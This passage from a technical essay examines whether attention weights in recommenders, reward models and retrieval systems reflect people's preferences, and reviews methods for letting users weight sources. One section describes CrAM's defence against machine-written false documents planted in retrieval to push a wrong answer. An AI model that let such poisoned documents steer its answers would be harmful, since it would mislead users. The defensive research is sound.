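Here eⱼ is the vector for the person's j-th past item, v_A is the vector for the advertisement, and a is a small neural network that compares the two and outputs a weight. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a swimmer clicks on an advertisement for goggles mostly because she bought a bathing suit, and the shoes she also bought hardly matter. If the advertisement were for socks, the shoes would presumably matter more. The weights therefore describe how a person's history relates to one advertisement, and the person has no single set of weights that could serve as a list of values.

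DIN also leaves out softmax, so its weights don't have to sum to one. Zhou and colleagues did this to preserve how strong an interest is. In their example, a person's history is 90 per cent clothes and 10 per cent electronics. An advertisement for a T-shirt should activate much more of that history than one for a phone, but softmax would give both the same total weight.

An example with two past purchases shows the difference. Suppose a person has bought walking boots, represented by the vector (1, 0), and a tent, represented by (0, 1). The small network's outputs in this example are invented.

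| Advertisement | Output for boots / tent | Softmax weights | Vector with softmax | Vector without softmax | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rucksack | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.73 / 0.27 | (0.73, 0.27) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 |
| Sandals | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.73 / 0.27 | (0.73, 0.27) | (1.0, 0.0) | 1.0 |

The outputs differ by 1.0 in both rows, so softmax produces the same summary of the person's interests for both advertisements. For the sandals, it also gives the tent 27 per cent of the weight, although the tent's output is zero. Without softmax, the rest of the model can take into account that the history is more relevant to the rucksack than to the sandals.

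Rescaling DIN's outputs into shares would discard the same information as it does for documents in a prompt. The boots would have a 75 per cent share for the rucksack and a 100 per cent share for the sandals, even though their output is higher for the rucksack.

The sum is an imperfect measure of interest too. If the person had bought ten pairs of boots, each with an output of 1.0, the sum for the sandals would be 10, whether they loved footwear or were a parent buying for a large family. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the sum approximates how intense a person's interests are "to some degree".

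DIN predicted clicks better than its predecessor. On Alibaba's advertising data, it raised the average AUROC per person from 0.597 to 0.603. In a live test lasting almost a month, a version with further training improvements raised the click rate by up to 10 per cent and advertising revenue per thousand displays by 3.8 per cent. The predecessor had no attention, so these gains support weighting a person's history by its relevance. They don't show how much omitting softmax contributed, because the comparisons don't include a version of DIN with softmax.

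The evidence about the weights themselves is a single illustration, in which past items similar to an advertisement received high weights. Clicks also depend on what the system displays. Alibaba ranked advertisements by predicted click rate and the advertiser's bid, so if no advertiser paid enough to show something a person would have valued, that person could not click on it.

### Weights on actors and directors

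The film recommender that Liu and colleagues built in 2019 comes closer to a statement of preferences, because it gives weights to attributes instead of past items. It starts from a network that links two films if the same person watched both. For each attribute, it keeps only the links between films that share it, such as films with an actor in common. A neural network then gives film i a separate vector h for each attribute k. The weight of that attribute for user u, who has the vector z, is

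weight(u, i, k) = exp(h(i, k) · z(u)) / Σ_m exp(h(i, m) · z(u))

where m runs over all the attributes. The model combines a film's attribute vectors using these weights. Training adjusts the vectors so that, for each user, two films they watched end up closer together than a watched film and a randomly chosen unwatched one.

The film data had three attributes: actors, director and genre. Liu and colleagues describe one viewer as keen on Johnny Depp. That viewer's weights were 0.60 for actors and 0.30 for director, which leaves 0.10 for genre. Someone who watched the same film because a friend picked it would also get three weights that sum to one, even though none of the attributes was the reason for watching. The viewing record may also fail to separate the attributes, since a person who follows a director will often see the same actors repeatedly.

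Liu and colleagues tested whether the weights identify users who care about actors. They selected the 40 users with the highest average weight on actors, the 40 with the lowest and 40 at random, and trained a new model without the actor network. Its recommendations were best for the users with low actor weights and worst for those with high ones.

We would expect this order if the weights were informative. However, the comparison is between groups after the removal, and the high-weight users may have been harder to predict from the start. The drop within each group would be better evidence, but even a clear drop would show only that information about actors helps to predict these users' choices. A person can choose films by their actors out of habit and still think the story matters most.

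### Removing films from a history

An analyst can test the attention weights in a recommender by ablation, as with documents. In *CLEAR*, Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues (2022) did this with BERT4Rec, a transformer that recommends the next item in a sequence, using a large set of film ratings. They looked for a counterfactual explanation, meaning the smallest set of past films whose removal changes the top recommendation.

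The baseline method uses attention weights directly to decide which films to remove. Nisimov and colleagues argue that this confuses direct and indirect links, because a film may receive attention only through its association with another film. Their method, CLEAR, tries to separate them:

1. Add the recommended film to the history, run the model, and take the attention matrix A from the last layer.
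2. Calculate K = AAᵀ and convert it into correlations, ρ(i, j) = K(i, j) / √(K(i, i) K(j, j)).
3. Test whether two films remain correlated when others are held constant, and use the results to draw a graph of possible causal links.
4. Remove small sets of films linked to the recommendation, starting with those closest to it in the graph, until the model recommends a different film.

For the third step, suppose film 1 has a correlation of 0.56 with the recommendation and 0.80 with film 2, and film 2 has a correlation of 0.70 with the recommendation. The partial correlation between film 1 and the recommendation, with film 2 held constant, is

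(0.56 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0

Film 1's whole connection with the recommendation runs through film 2, so CLEAR would try removing film 2 first.

CLEAR found a smaller set than the baseline, which uses plain attention weights directly, in about half of the histories and a larger one in 8 per cent. The baseline also had to run the recommender about three times as often. But CLEAR takes its information from the same attention matrix, so, as with AT2, the matrix contained the useful information and the raw weights were a poor way to extract it.

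Nisimov and colleagues also say their graphs represent user behaviour, assuming that a person's decisions follow several paths that separate and merge over time. Their experiment doesn't test that assumption. If removing a war film changes the recommendation, the film helps to explain what the recommender did, but not why the person watched it, which may have been for a history course.

### Reasons that users stated

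To find out why people choose, researchers have to ask them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *REASONER*, built a video platform to do so and collected answers from 2,997 paid users about 4,672 videos, all under three minutes long. The platform recommended videos at random. If users wanted to watch a video, they first selected the features that attracted them, mostly short tags such as an actor's name. After watching, they selected the most informative features and those that satisfied them most. They also had to watch the videos they had rejected.

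People's reasons for watching only partly matched the features that satisfied them afterwards. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of tags in both selections divided by the number in either, and it averaged 0.364. If someone selected three tags each time, that would mean about 1.6 tags in common. A weight that matched the first selection perfectly would therefore often fail to match the second, even though the same person made both on the same day.

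Chen and colleagues also trained ten recommenders to predict both a user's rating and the tags the user selected. The table shows three of these recommenders. The rating error is the root mean square error on a five-point scale. F1, scored out of 100, measures how well the predicted tags matched the user's reasons for watching.

| Model | Rating error (lower is better) | F1 for reasons (higher is better) |
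|---|---|---|
| LRPPM | 1.223 | 37.2 |
| MTER | 1.288 | 8.2 |
| SULM | 1.783 | 42.6 |

SULM predicted reasons best but had a much larger rating error than MTER, which predicted reasons worst. Training details also matter, since MTER's F1 rose to 35.0 when it learned to predict all three kinds of answer together. Still, a model can predict how much people like a video without recovering why they wanted to watch it, even when its training data includes their reasons. Most attention-based recommenders have less information because they learn from choices alone.

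These models explain a recommendation by predicting tags, so the benchmark doesn't test attention weights. Neither does the comparison in Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* Their system, RecPIE, has a language model write one reason why a person might like an item and one why they might not. A second model uses both texts to predict the person's rating. The language model's reward is

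R = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

so training favours explanations that make the prediction more accurate. On the REASONER data, RecPIE's explanations came closer to users' own reasons than those of 14 other systems. The advantage was modest. They covered about 30 per cent of the aspects that users mentioned, compared with 28 per cent for the best competitor.

RecPIE assigns attention weights to a positive and a negative explanation, and Wang and colleagues present these weights as how much each explanation influences the predicted rating. In their example of a five-star coffee shop rating, the weights were 0.92 for the positive explanation and 0.11 for the negative one. These sum to 1.03, so they can't be shares of a single total. On three other datasets, the positive explanation tended to receive more attention when the rating was high, and the negative one when it was low.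 This links the weights to ratings, but Wang and colleagues compared users' stated reasons only with the text of the explanations, not with the weights.

Wang and colleagues also asked 566 people to imagine having visited ten places and then choose the most informative explanation for a new recommendation. Participants chose RecPIE's explanation 61.5 per cent of the time. As the researchers acknowledge, this measures how plausible an explanation seems for an invented history, and the participants' own motives played no part.

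The REASONER data would allow a direct test of attention. A researcher could train a recommender with attention over a video's tags, using only users' decisions to watch or not, and check whether the tags with the largest weights are the ones each user selected as reasons. The test should include a baseline that always picks the most popular tags, since many users may give the same reasons.

### Personal values in book recommendations

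In *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Doting (2026) examined whether book recommendations reflect readers' personal values. Doting used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include universalism and hedonism, and a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to these values. With the dictionary, Doting profiled each reader from their Goodreads reviews and each recommendation list from the books' descriptions.

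Doting used a version of Kendall's τ to compare the order of the values in the two profiles. The agreement was weak but positive for standard recommenders, and adding the reader's profile to the recommender's input increased it. The increase is less surprising, because the recommender had received the kind of information that its recommendations were then tested for.

The weak agreement suggests that choices carry some information about values, but it may also come from shared topics. Doting inferred readers' values from their reviews rather than asking them. Someone who reviews a novel about a family feud will use words about family and conflict whether or not those things matter to them. If the recommender then suggests similar novels, their descriptions will contain similar words, so the two profiles will agree. The comparison also used whole recommendation lists, so it can't show whether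 any attention weights inside a recommender reflect values.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models also use choices. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

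A single score for a long answer gives little indication of which words earned it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed Attention Based Credit to divide it up. The method takes the reward model's attention over the answer's tokens and gives token t the reward

r(t) = α(t) r

where r is the whole answer's score and α(t) is the attention weight on the token. A setting controls how much of the score the method distributes in this way and how much it leaves at the end of the answer.

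Suppose the answer "Check with your doctor" has a score of 2.0, and its four words have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. "Doctor" receives 1.4 and each of the other words receives 0.2. If people had disliked the answer and scored it −2.0, the same weights would give "doctor" −1.4. As in AttnSR, the sign comes from the overall outcome, so if a rude answer containing sound advice has a negative score, the method penalises the advice as well as the rudeness.

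Chan and colleagues report that their method makes training faster and more stable. They also show that it leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, because the tokens' rewards still add up to the original score. This would be true even if the attention weights were wrong, since any fixed rule that preserves the total, even one that divides the score among the tokens at random, would keep the same ranking of complete answers. Faster training is some evidence that the weights identify useful words, but the raters only chose between whole answers, and they may have preferred one for its brevity, which isn't a property of any single word.

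Preference Transformer, which Kim, Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to control tasks such as simulated robots. People watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one. Earlier methods typically added up a reward for each moment and counted all moments equally. Preference Transformer gives each moment a weight w(t) from an attention layer and scores the clip by

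score = Σ_t w(t) r(t)

It then applies the formula above to the two scores. This allows for the possibility that a fall near the end decides a person's choice, whatever happened before. Kim and colleagues report that the weights pick out critical events in the clips and that agents trained with the model succeed at tasks where earlier methods fail.

A moment's contribution is its weight multiplied by its reward, so the weight alone doesn't determine it. If two moments have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 1 and 6, they contribute 0.8 and 1.2. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 with rewards of 4 and 1.5 produce the same contributions, although the larger weight is now on the other moment. A person's choice between clips can't show which set of weights and rewards is right. To find out which moment decided the choice, researchers could ask the person to mark it, or cut a moment from the clip and ask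 the person to choose again.

### Where people look and what they mark

Another approach compares a model's attention directly with people's attention, without using their choices. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, 2020) recorded the eye movements of 23 people as they read film plots and answered questions. Closer agreement with human gaze was associated with better answers in two older kinds of neural network, but not in XLNet, a transformer, which answered best.

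*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Eberle, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) compared models' attention with the gaze of people who read sentences to judge their sentiment or to find a relation between two things. Attention in pretrained models correlated with gaze to some extent, but training the models further on the same task did not increase the correlation. It should have increased if attention and gaze both reflected what matters for that task.

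Even close agreement would be weak evidence about values. Readers look longer at long and unusual words, so a patient might spend more time on the name of a blood-pressure drug than on the warning that matters most to them. Passages that people deliberately mark are better evidence of what they consider relevant. Averaged attention was good at finding such passages in Yan and colleagues' tests. But the people who marked them were looking for evidence that answered a question, and a user may care about something the question doesn't mention.

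### What the weights would have to match

The studies differ in what people supplied and in what, if anything, the researchers compared the attention weights with.

| Study or method | What people supplied | Kind of evidence | What researchers compared the weights with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Interest Network | Clicks, ratings and reviewed products | Choice | Similarity of past items to an advertisement, in one illustration |
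| Attribute-aware product networks | Ratings and purchases | Choice | Recommendation quality without actor data |
| CLEAR | Film histories | Choice | Effect of removing films |
| REASONER | Selected tags, ratings and comments | Stated reason, as well as choice | No comparison |
| RecPIE | Ratings and, on REASONER, selected reasons | Choice and stated reason | Ratings |
| Delft thesis | Book reviews | Value inferred from wording | No comparison |
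| Attention Based Credit | Comparisons of answers | Choice | Speed and stability of training |
| Preference Transformer | Comparisons of clips | Choice | Events in the clips |
| Gaze studies | Eye movements | Visual attention | Eye movements |

None of these studies compared attention weights with users' stated reasons or asked users for their considered values. A study of considered values would have to give people time to think about what they want from a recommender, and ask them again later to see whether their answers are stable. Researchers could then check whether the model's weights match those answers better than a simple count of past choices does.

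Some values may not fit into shares. The patient might say that an advertisement should never influence medical advice, however relevant it is. No division of 100 per cent among the agency, the forum and the advertisement can express that condition. Even a share close to zero wouldn't guarantee that the advertisement had no influence, as Pruthi and colleagues showed with their hidden-attention models.

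## Showing source weights to users and letting users set them

A developer who can't infer users' values from attention weights could instead show users the weights or let users set them. Showing the weights is useful only if it improves users' judgement, for instance by helping a patient notice when a medical AI assistant is wrong. If the display makes every answer look well founded, it raises users' confidence in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

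### What people infer from displays

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by study design, such as randomised trials and systematic reviews. A browser extension displayed a transformer's prediction and marked each word of the abstract according to its attention weight, averaged over the heads of the last layer. Depending on the condition, words with more attention had a darker background, darker text or a longer bar underneath. A control condition had no marking.

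The experts did not find the marked words very helpful. Carvallo and colleagues list average ratings from 1.57 to 2.58 out of 5, while the model's predicted probability scored above 4. Bars had the lowest ratings, although people can compare lengths more precisely than shades. On a 100-point workload questionnaire, a coloured background lowered mental demand to 37, from 46 with plain text, but the experts were most satisfied with their own performance when nothing was marked.

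Carvallo and colleagues measured perceived helpfulness and workload but did not test whether the experts classified articles more accurately. The model classified about 97 per cent of its test set correctly, so the experts would have had few errors to catch.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, came closer to measuring judgement. They assigned 180 people to nine groups and showed them the predictions of a neural network that identifies birds in photographs. Eight of the groups also saw explanations. Participants then guessed which images the network would classify correctly. Justified positive trust is the percentage of the network's correct classifications that a participant expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the percentage of its errors that the participant expected.

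Suppose the medical assistant answers eight of ten questions correctly. A patient who expects all ten answers to be right has a positive score of 100 per cent and a negative score of 0. Another patient expects seven of the eight right answers to be right and one of the two wrong answers to be wrong, and so scores 87.5 and 50 per cent. The second patient has better judgement about the assistant, despite having less confidence in it.

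Five of the groups saw heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to a prediction. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the group without explanations. Explanations based on concepts, such as how much stripes mattered for recognising a zebra, led to significantly higher scores than the heat maps. So did explanations of how an image would have to change to get a different prediction. The heat maps also didn't help people tell which of three networks was the most reliable.

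The heat maps that Akula and Zhu call attention-based came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, which estimate the importance of image regions without using attention weights, and the network wasn't a transformer. The result is a reason to doubt that highlighting improves judgement, but it is little evidence about transformer attention weights.

Most users of AI assistants see citations rather than heat maps. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues describe an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, and others saw citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions.

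People trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without, and five citations had no more effect than one. But the chatbot had not used any of the cited pages, even the relevant ones. It wrote each answer first, and the researchers' software then searched the web for pages that matched it.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Average trust was 7.55 for answers whose random citations participants had checked and 7.73 for answers without citations, which is not a significant difference. This comparison doesn't support the abstract's claim that random citations increased trust compared with no citations. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, by moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Because the comparison includes only random citations that participants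 checked, it doesn't show how random citations affect people who don't check them.

None of this is evidence that displaying weights improves judgement. Citations raised confidence, heat maps left judgement unchanged, and people who saw attention highlighting didn't find it useful. Highlighting can also mislead, as it did the three students in the test by Pruthi and colleagues. These experiments did not display a share for each source, such as "health agency 60%". Such a figure is like a citation with a number attached, so it might well raise confidence too. Researchers could test this by showing one group the real shares and another the same shares shuffled among the sources. If both groups were equally good at spotting wrong answers, the real shares would have given them no useful information.

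### Dividing the prompt among sources

Users could instead state which sources they want the assistant to draw on. A developer can apply these preferences when selecting text for the prompt, while the model processes that text, or in how the system is built.

Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026), in *W-RAG*, divide up the prompt. Their system drafts business documents from four knowledge bases, which contain company records, scientific papers, regulations, and market news. An ordinary search ranks all passages together, so one large knowledge base can crowd out the others. W-RAG ranks passages within each knowledge base and gives knowledge base j a number of tokens T(j):

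w(j) = 100 S(j) / Σ_k S(k)

T(j) = T_total × w(j) / 100

S(j) estimates a knowledge base's relevance, mostly from how well its topics match the request, and less from its general category and number of documents. It doesn't account for credibility, but users could replace w(j) with their own weights, an option that Dhulipala and colleagues mention. If a user gave four knowledge bases weights of 40, 35, 20 and 5, and there was room for 8,000 tokens, they would get 3,200, 2,800, 1,600 and 400 tokens.

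On healthcare documents, W-RAG's drafts met an average of 62 per cent of the requirements on a checklist. Drafts based on an ordinary search met 24 per cent, and drafts based on a search that matched topics but ranked all passages together met 32 per cent. GPT-4.1 wrote the drafts in all three cases. The gain supports balancing the sources, though it doesn't show that the drafts used them in the chosen proportions.

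To test that, Dhulipala and colleagues set the weights by hand to 40, 35, 20 and 5 per cent and rotated them so that each knowledge base received the lowest weight once. They matched every sentence of the draft to the most similar retrieved passage and counted the words matched to each knowledge base. The counts rose and fell with the weights. But a knowledge base that supplies more passages has more chances to contain the closest match, so its count could rise even if the model had ignored the sources, and ablation would be a better test.

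In the main experiment, agreement between intended and measured shares averaged between 0.60 and 0.74. The paper labels these figures as Jensen–Shannon divergences, but that measure can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so they must be the paper's fidelity score, where 1 is a perfect match. They are less impressive than they look, because a draft would score 0.69 even if half its words matched no source and the other half followed the weights exactly.

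Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, account for reliability at the same stage by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a rating for its type of source. Suppose the forum thread has a similarity of 0.80 and a rating of 0.5, while the agency's page has 0.70 and 0.9. The thread scores 0.40 and the page 0.63, so the page now ranks first. On 120 health documents, the method raised the proportion of relevant documents in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. The method depends on labels that correctly identify unreliable sources.

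### Changing attention during reading

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, keep every document in the prompt but reduce the attention on those with low credibility scores. The scores come from outside the model, and CrAM converts each one into a factor between 0 and 1:

c(s) = (score of s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In selected heads, it multiplies the attention weights on each source's tokens by a credibility factor c(s), leaves the other weights alone, and rescales them all to sum to one. The least credible source always gets a factor of zero, even if its score is fairly high. For example, scores of 9, 8 and 7 become factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.

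To select the heads, Deng and colleagues used 100 questions, each with a document that supported a wrong answer. They blocked that document in one head at a time and recorded how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. CrAM changes the heads where it fell most.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The false document is a news-style text that GPT-3.5 wrote to support a wrong answer. The ideal scores, set by the researchers, are 10 for true documents and 1 for the false one.

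| Documents and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Four Wikipedia passages | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| The same plus one false document | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| Ideal scores stated in the prompt | 29.9 | 53.5 |
| CrAM with ideal scores | 36.9 | 64.4 |
| CrAM with ideal scores, in every head | 22.4 | 51.5 |
| CrAM with scores from GPT-3.5 | 30.7 | 62.2 |
| Removing documents that GPT-3.5 scored low | 26.6 | 57.7 |

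CrAM undid most of the damage and worked better than stating the scores in the prompt. The ideal scores of 10 and 1 assume that somebody already knows which document is false. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses the same scores and treats them as an upper bound. Realistic scores could come from users, a second model (as in the table), or a detector such as A-Trust, but CrAM can't correct a wrong score.

With ideal scores, the false document received no attention in the selected heads, yet on Natural Questions the model scored higher with it (36.9) than without it (33.1). Deng and colleagues think this is because some false documents mention the right answer to deny it, as in a claim that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. If so, the document still influenced the answers despite receiving no attention in the heads that matter most, presumably through the other heads.

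*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces PASTA, a method that lets users mark the text they want a model to emphasise. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all unmarked tokens by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If the marked text had 5 per cent of a head's attention, it ends up with 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 84 per cent. PASTA also reduces the weight on any attention sink, so it could make a nearly inactive head active.

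PASTA selects attention heads by changing them one at a time on four tasks and keeping those that rank high on all four. In one task, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one, such as a sportsman's former and current sport. LLaMA-7B favoured the new fact in 58.5 per cent of cases without PASTA, 57.7 per cent when asterisks surrounded it, and 99.6 per cent when PASTA emphasised it. The model would presumably also have favoured a false statement that PASTA emphasised, since the method does not depend on whether the text is true.

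Emphasis can also make the rest of the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues asked an older model, GPT-J, to give a person's occupation in a fixed computer format, and emphasised the formatting instruction. Correctly formatted answers rose from 28.8 to 91.5 per cent, but correct occupations fell from 25.1 to 18.6 per cent. With LLaMA-7B, changing every attention head produced fewer correctly formatted answers than leaving the model unchanged.

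Later methods make the control more direct. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, let the user set a target share ψ of all attention for the marked text. If a head currently gives it a smaller share ψ₀, their method, SpotLight, adds log(ψ/ψ₀) to the attention scores of the marked tokens. After softmax, the new share is

ψ / (1 + ψ − ψ₀)

which falls short of the target unless the text already had that share. When Venkateswaran and Contractor emphasised the passages with the supporting facts on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B's exactly correct answers rose from 54 to 59 per cent. Their experiments used a target of only 0.1, and an extreme target made the output incoherent. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that a target of 0.3 significantly degraded performance in its own version of SpotLight.

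*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler method that adds the same fixed amount to the scores of the marked text in every head. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) change the marked tokens' keys instead of the weights. This works with fast implementations of attention that never store the full set of weights, and it adds about 0.03 seconds per answer, compared with about 1.03 for PASTA.

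### Keeping the sources apart

Once a model has mixed several sources, no setting can fully separate their contributions. Andrew Trask, founder of the non-profit OpenMined, has proposed attribution-based control, which would keep sources separable from the start. Data owners would decide which answers their data may support, and users would decide which sources inform the answers they receive.

So far, developers have built parts of such a system. RobustRAG, a 2024 method that Deng and colleagues describe, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, which requires running the model several times. In FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, different parts of the model learn from different training datasets, and an operator can leave a part out without retraining the rest. A component called a router still determines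 how much each remaining part contributes, so operators can choose which datasets to include but can't set a percentage for each.

Separate answers make it possible to give users' weights an exact meaning. If p(s) is the probability of an answer when the model reads only source s, the system can calculate

p = Σ_s w(s) p(s)

with weights w(s) that the user chooses. This is a single weighted average, like the estimator of Nadaraya and Watson, so a weight of 0.70 on A means that p rises by 0.007 when p(A) rises by 0.01. The drawback is that no single run can combine facts from two sources, as the question about Chicago's population at the time of the Great Fire may require.

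### Setting the agency to 70 per cent

Suppose the patient with the ibuprofen question wants the health agency's page (A) to count for 70 per cent. W-RAG would apply that figure to the page's share of the source text. The page already has 400 of the 550 source tokens, or 73 per cent, so the system would trim it slightly. In the earlier example, the page received only 50 per cent of the attention at 400 tokens, and nothing in W-RAG would raise that share.

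The methods that change attention could produce different results. The table treats the earlier averages as the weights of a single head: 0.050 for A, 0.030 for the forum thread (B) and 0.020 for the advertisement (C).

| Method and setting | Attention shares A / B / C | A's part of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% / 30% / 20% | 5% |
| CrAM with scores of 10, 7.1 and 0 | 70% / 30% / 0% | 5% |
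| PASTA with a factor of 0.43 | 70% / 18% / 12% | 11% |
| PASTA with its usual factor of 0.01 | 99% / 0.6% / 0.4% | 84% |
| SpotLight with a target of 70% | 93% / 4% / 3% | 42% |

CrAM and PASTA can both give source A a 70 per cent share, but only CrAM removes the advertisement. SpotLight's target is a share of all attention, including attention to the question and the instructions, so setting it to 70 per cent leaves almost no attention for the other two sources. That target is also far above the settings that degraded performance in tests. A control labelled "70 per cent" would need to make clear what the percentage refers to.

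Suppose the model answers from each source separately, and "check with a doctor" has a probability of 0.95 from A, 0.40 from B and 0.60 from C. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the combined probability is 0.665 + 0.080 + 0.060 = 0.805. Without A, the other weights become two thirds and one third, and the probability falls to 0.467. The reliance on A is the difference, 0.338. If all three sources gave 0.95, the reliance on A would be zero, although its weight would still be 0.70.

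### Checking what the setting changes

Even in this simple average, setting a source's weight doesn't determine how much the answer relies on that source. Weight and reliance are even less closely related in a transformer, because vector lengths, mixing between sources and what the model learned in training also affect the answer. Reliance is also a change in probability, so it has no fixed total of which A could supply 70 per cent.

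A developer can check the control by using ablation to measure the model's reliance on A at several settings. With A deleted, the control has no marked text to act on, so the answer's probability is the same at every setting. The invented results below compare advice the model already knew with a new warning that appears only on the agency's page.

| Attention share set for A | Known advice: probability / reliance on A | New warning: probability / reliance on A |
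|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.87 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.91 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.91 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
| A deleted | 0.85 | 0.05 |

At 70 per cent, the reliance on A is ten times as large for the new warning as for the known advice. Raising the share to 90 per cent reduces the reliance for the new warning, which could happen if too much emphasis on the page left too little attention for the question. A developer would need results for many questions of each kind before promising users that a higher setting makes the assistant rely more on their chosen source.

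The patient probably cares most about which source the answer follows when the sources disagree. The developer could test this with questions on which the health agency and the forum give opposite advice, swapping their order and counting how often the answer follows the agency. The control could then show that result, for example "follows the health agency in 9 of 10 disagreements", instead of an attention percentage.
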